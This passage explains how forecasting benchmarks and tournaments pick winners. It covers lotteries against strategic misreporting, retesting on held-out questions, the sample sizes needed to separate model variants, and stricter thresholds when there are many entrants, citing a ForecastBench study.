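Lotteries remove the incentive to misreport, but they don't help a developer choosing among its own variants. The variants don't misreport strategically, so a lottery would only make the choice depend more on luck. Retesting the top-scoring variants on new questions is more useful, though the developer has to keep those questions out of training and replace them after repeated use.

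More questions reduce the effect of luck, but they are hard to add for real-world forecasts, which take months to resolve. They also can't remove every incentive to exaggerate. If two forecasters agree on all of 1,000 events, one of them can still raise their chance of winning from 50% to 60% by changing a single forecast from 0.6 to 0.61. The average misreport is then tiny, so the forecasts remain useful even though honest reporting isn't always the best strategy.

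A developer can also require a statistically significant lead before declaring a winner. Telling the 0.7 and 0.8 variants apart, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, takes about 6,700 questions if their errors are independent. If the developer scores both confidence levels on the same answers, about 520 questions are enough, because chance variation in the answers affects both scores.

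The threshold must get stricter as the number of entrants grows. If 527 forecasters were exactly as good as a benchmark, about 26 of them would appear to beat it at the usual 5% level. *The copier line* examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, another AI forecasting benchmark, and found that none demonstrably beat the market prices they had been shown. A strict threshold can also hide real improvements. If a developer keeps the current model whenever the evidence is unclear, a variant that is better by 0.01 may need thousands of questions to replace it.
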